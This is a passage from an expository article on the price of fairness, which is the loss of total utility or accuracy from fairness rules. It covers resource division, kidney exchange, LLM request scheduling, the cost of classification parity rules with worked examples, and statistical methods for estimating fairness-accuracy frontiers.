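With two groups, the ratio is at most 3, a loss of 67%, whatever the supply and the parameters of the distributions. The ratios calculated for particular power laws were often around 1.1, a loss of 9%.

Dividing a resource in proportion to average demand also works well when demand is predictable. In *Fair Resource Allocation for Demands with Sharp Lower Tail Inequalities*, Mettanant and Fakcharoenphol (2021) considered groups whose demand falls more than a fraction ε below its average with probability at most δ. They proved that the proportional split then loses at most ε + δ of the best possible total, and that people's chances of getting the resource differ between groups by at most the same amount.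 For binomial demand, where each member of a group independently needs the resource with some probability, an average of about 920 candidates per group is enough to limit the loss to 11%. The guarantee is much weaker for small groups. With an average of 43.5 candidates, as in Philadelphia's District 15, it limits the loss only to about 42%.

### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. An exchange that maximises the number of transplants tends to pass over highly sensitised patients, who are incompatible with most donors. According to *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019), these patients wait three times as long as others.

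In *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (2014), Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm studied how many transplants an exchange would lose by giving priority to highly sensitised patients. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) reports their upper limit on this loss as 2/33 of transplants, or about 6%, as the pool of patient-donor pairs grows without bound. The 2025 paper derives limits that are typically below 1% for realistic mixes of blood types, if fewer than 40% of patients are highly sensitised.

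These limits are much lower than the clinic's losses for two reasons. Utility is the number of transplants, so a kidney counts the same whoever receives it, whereas a clinic place is worth a third less in group B. The supply also isn't entirely fixed, because every patient who joins a swap brings a donor. Priority for highly sensitised patients lowers the total only if it forces the exchange to choose a smaller set of swaps.

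Modern exchanges also use chains. A donor without a partner in need gives a kidney to a patient, whose partner gives to the next patient, and so on. In *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, McElfresh and Dickerson (2017) proved that the price of fairness stays small with chains. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) adds that, in this theory, the price eventually falls to zero as the number of chains grows. A survey, *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), describes earlier simulations in which longer chains helped highly sensitised patients without reducing other patients' chances.

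The limits of 6% and 1% are proved for very large pools, so an exchange with few pairs may lose more. A count of transplants also doesn't measure how urgently each patient needs one, so it can miss the theoretical advantage that *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* finds in putting time-critical patients ahead of highly sensitised ones.

### A market with equal budgets

Some institutions share out items through an artificial market, as business schools do with places on courses. Everyone gets the same budget of play money, and a computer finds prices at which each person can have their favourite bundle among those they can afford, with nothing left over. For divisible items, the resulting allocation maximises the product of people's utilities, so it is proportionally fair between individuals. But it may still treat groups differently, and Peysakhovich and Kroer tested two remedies in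 *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019).

The first makes the distribution of items the same in both groups. It replaces people's stated values with similar ones that no longer reveal their group, then runs the market on the altered values. Peysakhovich and Kroer showed that this breaks four properties of the ordinary market:

- The division is envy-free.
- Nobody would rather buy something else at the given prices.
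- No other division would help someone without hurting anyone else.
- In a large market, people gain almost nothing by lying about their values.

Suppose everyone values item 1 at 1, most people in group A value item 2 at less than 1, and most people in group B value it at more than 1. In an ordinary market, item 2 goes mainly to group B. If both groups must receive the same distribution of items, some people get the item they like less, and they could do better by misreporting what they want.

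The second remedy equalises the groups' average utility by giving a larger budget to the group that is worse off. It preserves the last three properties but only part of envy-freeness, because people with the smaller budget may envy those with the larger one.

Both tests used film ratings to simulate 1,000 users dividing 1,000 films. Equal distributions for men and women worsened each measure, including total utility, by 5% to 10%. The full price of fairness is higher, because the baseline was the ordinary market, which already sacrifices some total utility for fairness between individuals.

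In the test of unequal budgets, the ordinary market produced a gap of only about 5% in average utility between groups, so Peysakhovich and Kroer multiplied one group's values by 0.75 to widen it to about 25%. Larger budgets closed that gap with little effect on the geometric mean of utilities. But a proportionally fair division doesn't depend on the units used to measure utility, so most of the gap came from rescaling one group's values.

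### Computing time for language models

Companies that run language models serve many customers on the same processors, so a customer who sends very long or frequent requests can delay everyone else's. Total utility is usually measured as throughput, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the system processes per second.

An early fair scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), always serves the customer who has received the fewest tokens so far. This approximates max-min fairness, but it can waste work because it tends to separate requests that begin with the same text. When the system handles such requests close together, it can process the shared text once and keep the result in memory.

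Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) relaxed VTC's strict order in *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving*. Their scheduler, DLPM, gives each customer a credit and serves the requests with the most reusable text first, skipping customers who have used up their credit until everyone's is renewed. They proved that the difference in service between two customers with waiting requests never exceeds a fixed amount. In tests on up to eight processors, a version for several machines reached up to 2.87 times VTC's throughput. VTC's strict order therefore reduced throughput by up to 65% relative to another fair scheduler, a loss that fairness doesn't require. *Equinox* (2025), a scheduler that also takes waiting times into account, reached up to 1.3 times VTC's throughput on records of real traffic.

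Cao and colleagues found that their system also usually matched or beat schedulers with no fairness rule. It fell behind one of those schedulers when it ran on eight processors and customers asked short questions about long documents, because reprocessing a document takes far longer than writing the answer.

Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, measured speed and delay on one processor running an 8-billion-parameter model. Their system, FairInference, aims to cap how much later a customer with modest demand receives each token than if every customer had a fixed share of the machine. In one test, three customers asked for 50 tokens per request and a fourth asked for 6,000. The table compares each system with SGLang, which has no fairness rule. The last column shows the time within which 99% of the three modest customers' requests received their first token.

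| System | Input tokens per second | Output tokens per second | Loss of output | Loss if output counts double | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | 1,238 | 1,402 | 0% | 0% | 217 s |
| VTC | 1,479 | 1,145 | 18% | 7% | 93 s |
| DLPM | 1,278 | 1,197 | 15% | 9% | 74 s |
| FairInference, 5 s tolerance | 1,844 | 1,261 | 10% | −8% | 1.1 s |
| FairInference, no tolerance | 1,853 | 918 | 35% | 9% | 1.1 s |
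| Fixed share of memory | 1,634 | 860 | 39% | 17% | 0.9 s |

The fifth column adds input tokens to twice the output tokens, the weights that Cao and colleagues use. For FairInference with a five-second tolerance, the sign of the result depends on the choice of utility. SGLang produces more output because it fills the machine with the fourth customer's long answers, but it processes fewer of the other customers' requests.

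In a second test, seven customers replayed real chatbot conversations alongside one heavy user. FairInference with a five-second tolerance produced 11% more output than SGLang and processed 2.5 times as much input. SGLang was therefore not the utilitarian optimum, so these comparisons with it don't measure the price of fairness. Still, an operator could gain throughput on this workload by replacing SGLang with a fairer system.

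Yao and Zhou (2026), in *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling*, apply fairness to requests instead of customers. Processors handle requests in batches, and the longest request in a batch largely determines how long each step takes, so long requests slow down short ones. Their fairness rule limits how far apart the requests in a batch may be in their progress. They proved that their algorithm achieves at least three quarters of the best throughput possible under this rule when all requests are known in advance. This result doesn't measure the price of fairness, because it compares two fair schedules.

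In one of Yao and Zhou's examples, fairness reduces throughput by a third. A processor that handles two requests at a time has one request of 1,001 tokens and 1,001 requests of one token each. Without a fairness rule, it runs the short requests one after another alongside the long one and finishes in 1,001 steps. If requests in a batch must be at exactly the same point, only one short request can run with the long one and the other 1,000 have to run in pairs, so the work takes 1,501 steps. Yet Yao and Zhou proved that, in their cost model, the fair schedule earns more profit if the long request is long enough, because short requests no longer incur the cost of running beside it.

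## Calculating the cost of equal-rate rules

An equal-rate rule such as demographic parity can reduce a classifier's accuracy even when there is no fixed supply to share out, though never by more than half. That limit is too loose for most decisions. Anyone who knows the distribution of scores in each group can calculate the smallest possible loss exactly, by finding the changes to decisions that satisfy the rule with the least loss of accuracy and adding up those losses.

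### What one changed decision costs

Let η be the probability that a person's true label is positive, given everything the model knows about them. Accepting this person is correct with probability η, and refusing them is correct with probability 1 − η. The most accurate classifier therefore accepts everyone with η above 1/2. Reversing one of its decisions lowers the expected number of correct decisions by

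|2η − 1|.

Reversing the decision for a person with a score of 0.5 doesn't change the expected number of correct decisions. A reversal lowers that number by 0.2 at a score of 0.4, by 0.6 at a score of 0.8, and by 1 if the label is certain.

For a lender that gains one unit on a repaid loan and loses one on a default, these amounts are also the lost profit. Demographic parity cost the lender 60 units because the lender had to approve 300 people with a 40% chance of repaying, at an expected loss of 0.2 units each. If a default costs more than a repaid loan earns, the break-even score is higher than 1/2, and reversing a decision costs an amount proportional to the distance between η and that score.

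The most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity usually needs a different threshold for each group. Demographic parity restricts only what share of each group the classifier accepts, not which people. If it accepts someone with a score of 0.4 and refuses someone in the same group with a score of 0.8, swapping the two leaves the acceptance rate unchanged and raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.8. The best classifier therefore accepts the people with the highest scores in each group. When the groups' score distributions differ, the same acceptance rate usually corresponds to a different threshold in each.

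Equal opportunity also leads to one threshold per group, because accepting the highest scores reaches a given share of the positives with the fewest mistakes. Equalised odds has to match two rates at once, so it usually needs lotteries as well.

### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each. In A, 50 people score 0.8, compared with 30 in B, and everyone else scores 0.4. Without a fairness rule, the classifier accepts everyone who scores 0.8. On average, it classifies 70 people in A and 66 in B correctly, for an overall accuracy of 0.68.

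Demographic parity requires the classifier to close a gap of 20 acceptances. Refusing 20 high scorers in A would lose 20 × 0.6 = 12 correct decisions, while accepting 20 low scorers in B, chosen at random, would lose only 20 × 0.2 = 4. The second option lowers accuracy to 0.66, so the price of fairness is 2.9%.

With more groups or more scores, the best common acceptance rate is the one at which accepting another 1% of every group would not change accuracy. At that rate, the groups' thresholds, weighted by group size, average 1/2. In the example, the threshold is 0.4 in B and can be 0.6 in A, because nobody in A scores between 0.4 and 0.8. An analyst can use this weighted average to check the output of software that sets the thresholds.

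For equal opportunity, the analyst counts positives instead of people. The unconstrained classifier accepts 40 of the 60 expected positives in A but only 24 of the 52 in B. To reach the same share in B, it must accept 10.7 more positives. Only 40% of the low scorers are positive, so it has to accept 26.7 more people on average and makes 5.3 fewer correct decisions.

For equalised odds, the simplest method is to plot the share of positives accepted in each group against the share of negatives accepted. Each threshold gives one point, and a group's points form its ROC curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds reaches any point on the straight line between them, and adding random decisions reaches the points below. Equalised odds allows only points that both groups can reach. At the most accurate of these points in this example, the classifier accepts 50% of positives and 18.75% of negatives.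 To get there, it refuses a quarter of the high scorers in A and accepts five of the 70 low scorers in B, for a loss of 7.5 + 1 = 8.5 correct decisions.

| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Accuracy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 0.680 | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 0.660 | 2.9% |
| Equal opportunity | 50 | 56.7 | 0.653 | 3.9% |
| Equalised odds | 37.5 | 35 | 0.638 | 6.3% |

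### When prediction is perfect

A perfect predictor knows every label, so each reversal costs a whole correct decision. Suppose demographic parity sets the same acceptance rate q for every group. In a group with base rate p, the classifier must then get at least a fraction |p − q| of the decisions wrong, because each error changes the number of acceptances by only one. It can also keep the errors down to that fraction, by accepting positives before negatives. If each group makes up a share w of the population, the total loss is the sum of

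w × |p − q|

over all groups. Raising q slightly adds errors in groups whose base rate is below q and removes them in groups whose base rate is above it. The loss is therefore smallest when q is the weighted median of the base rates, the value with no more than half of the population in groups below it and no more than half in groups above it. The cost of demographic parity is the weighted mean distance of the base rates from that median.

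For example, three groups might make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population and have base rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted median is 0.5, because the first group is more than half of the population. The loss is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.09, or nine percentage points of accuracy. A designer who instead kept the overall acceptance rate at 41%, the average base rate, would lose 10.8 points.

Unlike the fair-division bounds, the loss depends on the spread of the base rates rather than the number of groups. It would still be nine points if each of the three groups were split into ten subgroups with the original group's base rate. Equal opportunity and equalised odds cause no loss here, because a perfect predictor already satisfies both.

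*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) proves a formula for the lowest possible error rate under demographic parity. The formula covers imperfect prediction and any number of groups and labels. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Here the movement is from people's scores to their decisions. Accepting someone with a score of 0.8 moves them by 0.2, which is also the chance that the decision is wrong. The lowest possible error rate is the smallest average movement that gives every group the same distribution of decisions. A linear program can find it by choosing how many people to accept at each score in each group. With more than two labels and perfect prediction, |p − q| becomes half the sum of the absolute differences in label shares.

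When prediction is perfect, demographic parity causes no loss only if all groups have the same base rate. Xian and colleagues point out that with an imperfect score, parity can cause a loss even when base rates are equal. Both of the lender's groups had a base rate of 50%, and demographic parity still cost 11% of the profit. An imperfect score can also allow parity without loss when base rates differ. If half of A scores 0.9 and half 0.4, while half of B scores 0.7 and half 0.2, the most accurate classifier already accepts half of each group.

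The weighted-median formula can also give an upper limit on the accuracy lost when no scores are available. The calculation uses the current model's acceptance rates in place of the base rates, and the result is the share of decisions reversed by moving every group to the median acceptance rate. Each reversal loses at most one correct decision, so the loss in accuracy can't exceed that share. In the worked example, acceptance rates of 50% and 30% limit the loss to ten points. The actual loss is two points, because the extra people accepted have scores close to break-even.

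### Results from 2017 to 2019

Hardt and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each group in 2016, a year before Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved such thresholds optimal for bail decisions. The most complicated case is a rule that requires equal false positive rates, where a false positive is a detained defendant who would not have committed a violent crime.

The proof for this case starts with a rule that detains some low-risk defendants while releasing higher-risk ones in the same group. Releasing a low-risk defendant removes more expected false positives than detaining a higher-risk one adds. The court can therefore detain more people without raising the false positive rate, and the extra detainees are people who would have committed a violent crime. The same change improves any rule that doesn't use a threshold.

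Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the drawbacks of equal-rate rules using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years and set every rule to detain 30% of defendants. With a single threshold, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants would be detained. The table compares three fairness rules with that threshold. "Low risk" means that the person would have been released under the single threshold.

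| Rule | Detainees who are low risk | Rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These increases are percentages of the crime that released defendants commit, whereas a price of fairness would be a percentage of the crime that detention prevents. If detention prevented 80 crimes for every 100 that released defendants committed, a 9% increase would mean nine more crimes, and the price would be nine of the 80, or 11%. The price would be higher still if the cost of detention, which is the same under every rule, were subtracted from the benefit.

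Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, studied rules that permit a gap between groups. They proved that these rules cause no loss unless the permitted gap is smaller than the unconstrained classifier's gap. If the gap is a difference in rates, each further point of reduction adds at least as much loss as the one before. In the worked example, removing the first ten points of the gap lowers accuracy by one point and removing the last ten lowers it by another, because everyone whose decision changes has the same score. With a wider range of scores, the loss per point would rise as the classifier moved further from the break-even score. The result about further reductions does not cover rules about the ratio between acceptance rates, such as a requirement that one group's rate be at least 80% of another's.

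When the best fair classifier needs no lottery, Menon and Williamson's formula for the loss is the average distance between η and the break-even score, with everyone whose decision stays the same counted as zero. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, derived the same quantity for a broader class of rules. They define the price of fairness constraints additively, as the increase in the error rate. This increase equals twice the average of |η − 0.5|, again counting unchanged decisions as zero. In the worked example, demographic parity changes the decision for 10% of the population, all with a score of 0.4, so the price is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. The loss is small when the rule's adjustment to people's scores pushes few people across the break-even point, or only people close to it.

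*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves that if a model accepts two groups at the same rate, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Each group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and the shared acceptance rate, and those two distances add up to at least the difference between the base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more. If the rule permits a gap in acceptance rates, the lower limit on the sum of the error rates falls by the size of the gap.

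This limit is a minimum for a model's total error, not for the loss from fairness, and an ordinary model may already make more errors than that minimum. The paper's experiment is an example. In the Adult data, from the 1994 American census, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this, then retrained it with an increasingly strong penalty on information that reveals a person's sex.

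| Penalty | Error rate | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

With a penalty of 5, the theorem requires the two error rates to add up to at least 16.5%. The unconstrained network's total was already far higher, at 27.5%, so the theorem can't be used to predict how much accuracy the penalty would remove. Measured accuracy fell by 0.9 points. A perfect predictor with the same permitted gap would lose 5.4 points, according to the weighted-median formula. Parity can reduce accuracy less for an imperfect model because many people have scores near the break-even point, where changing a decision has little effect on expected accuracy.

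In the last row, raising the penalty from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points but added 3.5 points of error. Accepting another 0.4% of women with the network in the third row would have narrowed the gap by the same amount. Since women make up a third of the data, this would have added at most 0.13 points of error. Almost all of the extra error therefore came from the training method rather than from narrowing the gap.

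### Several criteria at once

The accuracy lost by imposing several fairness criteria together can't be found by adding up the losses from each. In the worked example, demographic parity alone lowers accuracy by two points and equalised odds alone by 4.25, but imposing both lowers it by 12. Equalised odds requires the classifier to accept the same share of positives in both groups and the same share of negatives in both. Because the groups have different base rates, 60% and 52%, their overall acceptance rates can then match, as demographic parity requires, only if those two shares are equal. In that case the decisions carry no information about the labels, and the most accurate option is to accept everyone.

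Allowing a small gap in acceptance rates removes most of this loss. The best classifier under equalised odds accepts 37.5% of A and 35% of B. If demographic parity allows a gap of 2.5 points, this classifier satisfies both rules and the combined loss is 4.25 points.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) turned the plotting method for equalised odds into a general procedure. Once a group's base rate is known, the shares of its positives and negatives that are accepted determine its acceptance rate, accuracy and most other rates that a fairness rule might equalise. The procedure therefore searches for the best pair of shares for each group instead of searching through classifiers.

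For most criteria this is a linear program, but two need an extra step. Predictive parity requires that the same fraction of accepted people be positive in every group, and equal false omission rates require the same for refused people. These fractions are ratios of two quantities that both depend on the classifier, so the conditions are not linear. They become linear once the common value is fixed, so Jiang and Dobriban try a grid of values and solve a linear program for each.

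They tested the method with two groups on COMPAS, another version of the Broward County data, and with five groups on ACSIncome, a large set of American census data on income. The "four criteria" in the table are demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates and predictive parity, each with a permitted gap of five points. The rows for demographic parity alone come from a competing method, which left a gap of about six points. In the last row, the permitted gap is ten points.

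| Data | Requirement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Demographic parity | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.5% |
| COMPAS | Four criteria | 0.68 | 0.61 | 10% |
| ACSIncome | Demographic parity | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.3% |
| ACSIncome | Four criteria | 0.79 | 0.69 | 13% |
| ACSIncome | Equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal false omission rates | 0.78 | 0.57 | 27% |

A better algorithm using the same scores could not have reduced these losses much. Jiang and Dobriban also calculated the best possible result for someone who could see the test data in advance, and it was at most one point more accurate in each test of several criteria.

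Enforcing some criteria can also widen the gaps on others. On ACSIncome, enforcing only demographic parity raised the gap in predictive parity from 23 points to 35. Meeting the three criteria in the last row doubled the gap in acceptance rates, from 24 points to 48, and raised the gap in false positive rates from 9 points to 57. When the researchers required false omission rates to match within five points as well, they often found no classifier that met all the criteria.

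The one-half limit on the loss of accuracy doesn't extend to predictive parity, because accepting or refusing everyone may not satisfy that rule. If a classifier accepts everyone, the fraction of each group's accepted people who are positive equals that group's base rate, so predictive parity fails whenever base rates differ. If it refuses everyone, that fraction is undefined.

### Several attributes at once

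A designer who wants to protect people by sex, ethnicity and age can apply a rule to each attribute separately or to every combination of them. The second option, intersectional fairness, is stricter. With two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands, this means comparing 30 groups.

Demographic parity can reduce accuracy when it is required for combinations of attributes, even if it doesn't when required for each attribute separately. Suppose older women, younger women, older men and younger men each make up a quarter of the population. The base rate is 0.6 for older women and younger men, and 0.4 for younger women and older men. Women, men, older people and younger people then each have an overall base rate of 0.5, so a perfect predictor satisfies parity for sex and for age. Requiring parity between all four groups lowers the best possible accuracy by ten points, because each group's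 base rate is 0.1 away from the median of 0.5.

Dividing the population more finely can never reduce the loss from demographic parity, since any classifier that satisfies it for the smaller groups also satisfies it for the larger ones. If the largest group in the three-group example consists of two halves with base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted median falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the loss rises from nine points to 13.

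Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derived the most accurate classifier for both versions. It compares each person's score with a threshold that depends on a weighted sum of their probabilities of belonging to each group. Earlier work on several attributes mostly dealt with exact equality or differences between rates, but Yang and colleagues also covered accuracy parity and limits on the ratio between rates.

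### When the model can't use group membership

Many deployers don't know people's group membership or may not use it in their decisions. They can't set a threshold for each group, but they can still adjust the threshold for each person. Menon and Williamson proved that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity then accepts a person if

η > 1/2 + λ(g − s),

where g is the probability that the person belongs to the group with the higher acceptance rate, judging by their other features, and s is that group's share of the population. The number λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and the designer raises it until the permitted gap is met. The more likely someone is to belong to the favoured group, the higher their threshold. For equal opportunity, the adjustment multiplies the score instead of shifting the threshold, and it uses the probability of group membership among people with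 a positive label.

If the model knows the group, g is always 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to one threshold per group. In the worked example, λ = 0.2 gives thresholds of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) also treats known membership as a special case of inferred membership.

The accuracy lost to parity therefore depends on how well other features reveal the group. Suppose the classifier in the worked example uses only the score. Parity then requires it to accept high and low scorers at the same rate, because accepting high scorers more often would favour A. The most accurate way to do this is to accept everyone, which gives an accuracy of 0.56. Now suppose the classifier also uses which of two districts a person lives in. Most of A lives in the north and most of B in the south, and once the score is known, the district adds no information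 about a person's label. The classifier can then accept some low scorers in the south.

| What the classifier knows besides the score | Accuracy under demographic parity | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 0.660 | 2.9% |
| A district that matches the group for 90% of people | 0.657 | 3.4% |
| A district that matches the group for 60% of people | 0.624 | 8.3% |
| Nothing | 0.560 | 18% |

A good proxy is almost as useful as the group itself, but it shifts some of the benefit to different people. With the 90% proxy, low scorers from A who live in the south have a 34% chance of acceptance, while low scorers from B who live in the north have no chance.

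In this example, hiding the group leaves the unconstrained classifier's accuracy at 0.68. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found something similar in Broward County, where adding race to their model did not improve its predictions. If group membership does help to predict the label, hiding it lowers accuracy, and the price of fairness doesn't include that loss.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to any number of labels and groups. Under demographic parity, the classifier takes each label's probability for a person and adds or subtracts an amount that depends on how much more likely than average the person is to belong to each group. It then chooses the label with the highest result.

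In tests on four datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that fairness usually reduced accuracy. On the Adult data, however, enforcing equalised odds sometimes raised accuracy, which they attribute to a reduction in the model's bias. Unless such a gain is due to chance, the ordinary model they started from, a logistic regression, was not the utilitarian optimum.

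## Estimating the price from data

The exact calculations for equal-rate rules require the true distribution of scores in each group. An analyst usually has only a sample of past cases, so the result is an estimate. It can be wrong because of chance variation in the sample, errors in the recorded labels, or missing outcomes.

### The procedure

1. Divide the data at random into a training set, a selection set and a test set.
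2. On the training set, fit models with no fairness rule, then models with a penalty for unfairness, and raise the weight of the penalty in small steps.
3. On the selection set, plot each model's total utility against its gap between groups. The models that no other model beats on both counts form the estimated frontier. Pick the one with the highest total, and the one with the highest total among those whose gap is within the permitted limit.
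4. On the test set, calculate the totals of these two models and the price.
5. Draw people from the test set at random, with replacement, to make thousands of new test sets of the same size, and recalculate the price on each. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. Statisticians call this method the bootstrap.

Some methods need only one trained model to trace the whole curve of error against bias. Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, do this by setting the balance between the two after training.

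The confidence interval is often wide. If a test set contains 500 people from a group and the model is right about 80% of them, the standard error of that accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. Many reported losses are no larger than that. Jiang and Dobriban, for instance, found losses of about one point when they tested demographic parity. Fish and colleagues judged a German credit dataset of about a thousand records too small for a significant conclusion.

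Testing both models on the same people makes the estimated loss more precise, because only people whose decisions differ affect it. In the example with 100 people in each group, demographic parity changed the decision for 10% of people and lowered accuracy from 68% to 66%. With a test set of 1,000, the standard error of that two-point loss is 1.0 point if both models are tested on the same people and 2.1 points if each has its own sample. Even when both are tested on the same people, the interval for the price runs from about 0% to 6%. Estimating the loss to within one point takes about 3,800 people.

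The gap between groups is harder to measure than the loss. Equal opportunity, for example, depends only on people with a positive label. If each group has 500 people, 100 of them with a positive label, and the model accepts 80% of those 100, the standard error of the gap is 5.7 percentage points. A model that seems to satisfy the rule exactly may therefore miss it by ten points, in which case the analyst has estimated the price of a looser rule than intended. This usually shows up as a gap that is within the limit on the selection set but exceeds it on the test set.

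When an analyst picks the best of many models, its measured accuracy tends to be too high. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and the analyst measures each on a separate sample of 500, the best will appear to have about 83%. The bias is smaller when the models share a sample, but it still matters if the analyst tries one ordinary model and 20 fair ones, because fairness may then seem to raise accuracy. Measuring the chosen model on a fresh test set removes this bias.

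The bootstrap in step 5 also treats the two models as fixed, although another training set would have produced different ones. To include that variation, the analyst must repeat the whole procedure on new splits. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, averages its results over five splits.

### The loss from estimation

A small training set makes the models themselves worse. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, which they revised in October 2026, analysed this for a linear model that two groups, red and blue, must share. The designer picks a weight λ and wants the model that minimises

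λ × (mean squared error in red) + (1 − λ) × (mean squared error in blue).

If 90% of people are red, giving the red group's error a weight of λ = 0.9 minimises total error, and λ = 0.5 gives the groups equal importance. A model fitted to a sample has a higher weighted error than the best possible model, and the difference is the loss from estimation.

This loss can be small even when each group's error changes a lot. Suppose the model uses one feature, which varies equally in both groups. The best slope is 1 for red and 3 for blue, so with equal weights the target is 2. If random noise adds 1 to each group's error, both groups have an error of 1 + 1 = 2 at the target. A fitted slope of 2.1 gives red an error of 2.21 and blue an error of 1.81. The average error rises by only 0.5%, but the gap between the groups grows from zero to 0.40.

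The same thing happens in general, because the target minimises the weighted error. Missing the target by a small amount e raises the weighted error in proportion to e², but changes each group's own error roughly in proportion to e. Fallah and colleagues proved that, in a simple version of their model with large samples, each group has about an even chance of ending up better off than at the target, although both can't be better off at once. An analyst can spot the problem by refitting the model on new samples and seeing that the gap between groups changes while the total weighted error hardly does.

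Estimation can also inflate the price of fairness, because a fair model often relies more on the group with less data. Suppose a training set has 900 red and 100 blue people, with ten features that follow the same known normal distribution in both groups. By Fallah and colleagues' formula, fitting the model with λ = 0.9 adds 1.0% of the noise variance to each group's expected error, while λ = 0.5 adds 3.1%. With enough data, about two percentage points of the measured difference between these models would disappear. To check for this, one can train on half the data, then on all of it, and see whether the price falls.

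Choosing whom to sample can reduce the loss too. With 500 people from each group instead of 900 and 100, the loss at λ = 0.5 falls from 3.1% to 1.0%. If the designer knows how the features vary in each group, which a lender can learn from application files without waiting for repayments, the best ratio of red to blue observations is approximately

λσ_r / ((1 − λ)σ_b) × √(t_r/t_b).

Here σ is the standard deviation of a group's noise, and t measures how widely its features vary in the directions that affect the weighted error. A group needs more observations if it has more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied features.

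Having to estimate the variation of the features from the same sample adds a second source of error. The best compromise between the groups' slopes depends on that variation, so a mistake about it increases the loss more when the slopes are further apart. This part of the loss is smallest when the groups' samples are the same size, whatever the weights. In simulations, the best share of red observations moved from near λ towards one half as the groups became more different.

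Even with equal samples, however, one group can still lose more than the other. Data from either group improve the shared model for both, but the same mistake in a slope causes larger errors in a group whose features vary more. When Fallah and colleagues simulated 30 people per group and made the blue group's features vary more, the blue group's error rose more than the red group's. When the features varied equally but the samples were unequal, the two groups' errors rose by about the same amount.

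The designer may look at the whole estimated frontier before choosing λ, because Fallah and colleagues proved a bound that holds for every λ at once. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. Their exact results are for linear models, but they found roughly the same effects in logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

### Testing whether a better model exists

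Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, estimate the frontier without training a model for each weight. If a classifier may randomise, the set of achievable pairs of group errors is convex, so the straight lines that touch it from every direction determine its shape. Each line corresponds to a pair of weights on the two groups' errors and gives the lowest weighted error that any rule can achieve. They estimate this minimum by predicting how much each person would add to the weighted error if accepted and if refused, taking the smaller amount, and averaging over everyone. When the weights equal the groups' shares of the population, the result is the lowest possible total error, which is the right baseline for measuring the price of fairness.

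Liu and Molinari proved that in large samples the errors in these estimates follow a known distribution jointly across all directions. An analyst can therefore test whether a model is on the frontier and whether leaving out a feature is optimal, and can compute a confidence interval for a model's distance from the fairest point on the frontier. The theory assumes features that vary smoothly, so they suggest adding a little noise to features that take only a few values.

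Their frontier includes every possible rule, even those that a hospital could not use because it can enrol only 3% of its patients. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that allows for such limits. The analyst uses half of the data to find a promising alternative to the current model. On the other half, the alternative must be significantly more accurate for each of the two groups and significantly fairer. Each of these three comparisons has a p-value, the probability of so strong a result if there were no improvement, and the analyst keeps the largest. After repeating this with new splits, the analyst concludes that the model can be improved only if the median of the p-values kept is below 0.025, for a test at the 5% level.

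Using the median guards against manipulation, because someone who wanted to prove discrimination could otherwise keep splitting the data until one split gave a significant result. If the splits were independent, 14 attempts would produce a false positive about half the time.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a hospital's program for high-risk patients, with data on 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. They measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients in each group had the following year, and unfairness by the difference between the groups. The hospital could have cut that difference by 64% without losing accuracy for either group. But when they measured accuracy by the enrolled patients' health costs, they couldn't establish any improvement.

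A significant result means the current model is off the frontier, so some of its unfairness can be removed without reducing performance. It doesn't give the price of fairness relative to the best model. A nonsignificant result is ambiguous, because there may be too little data or the search for an alternative may be too weak. Auerbach and colleagues note that a different search method could then reverse the finding.

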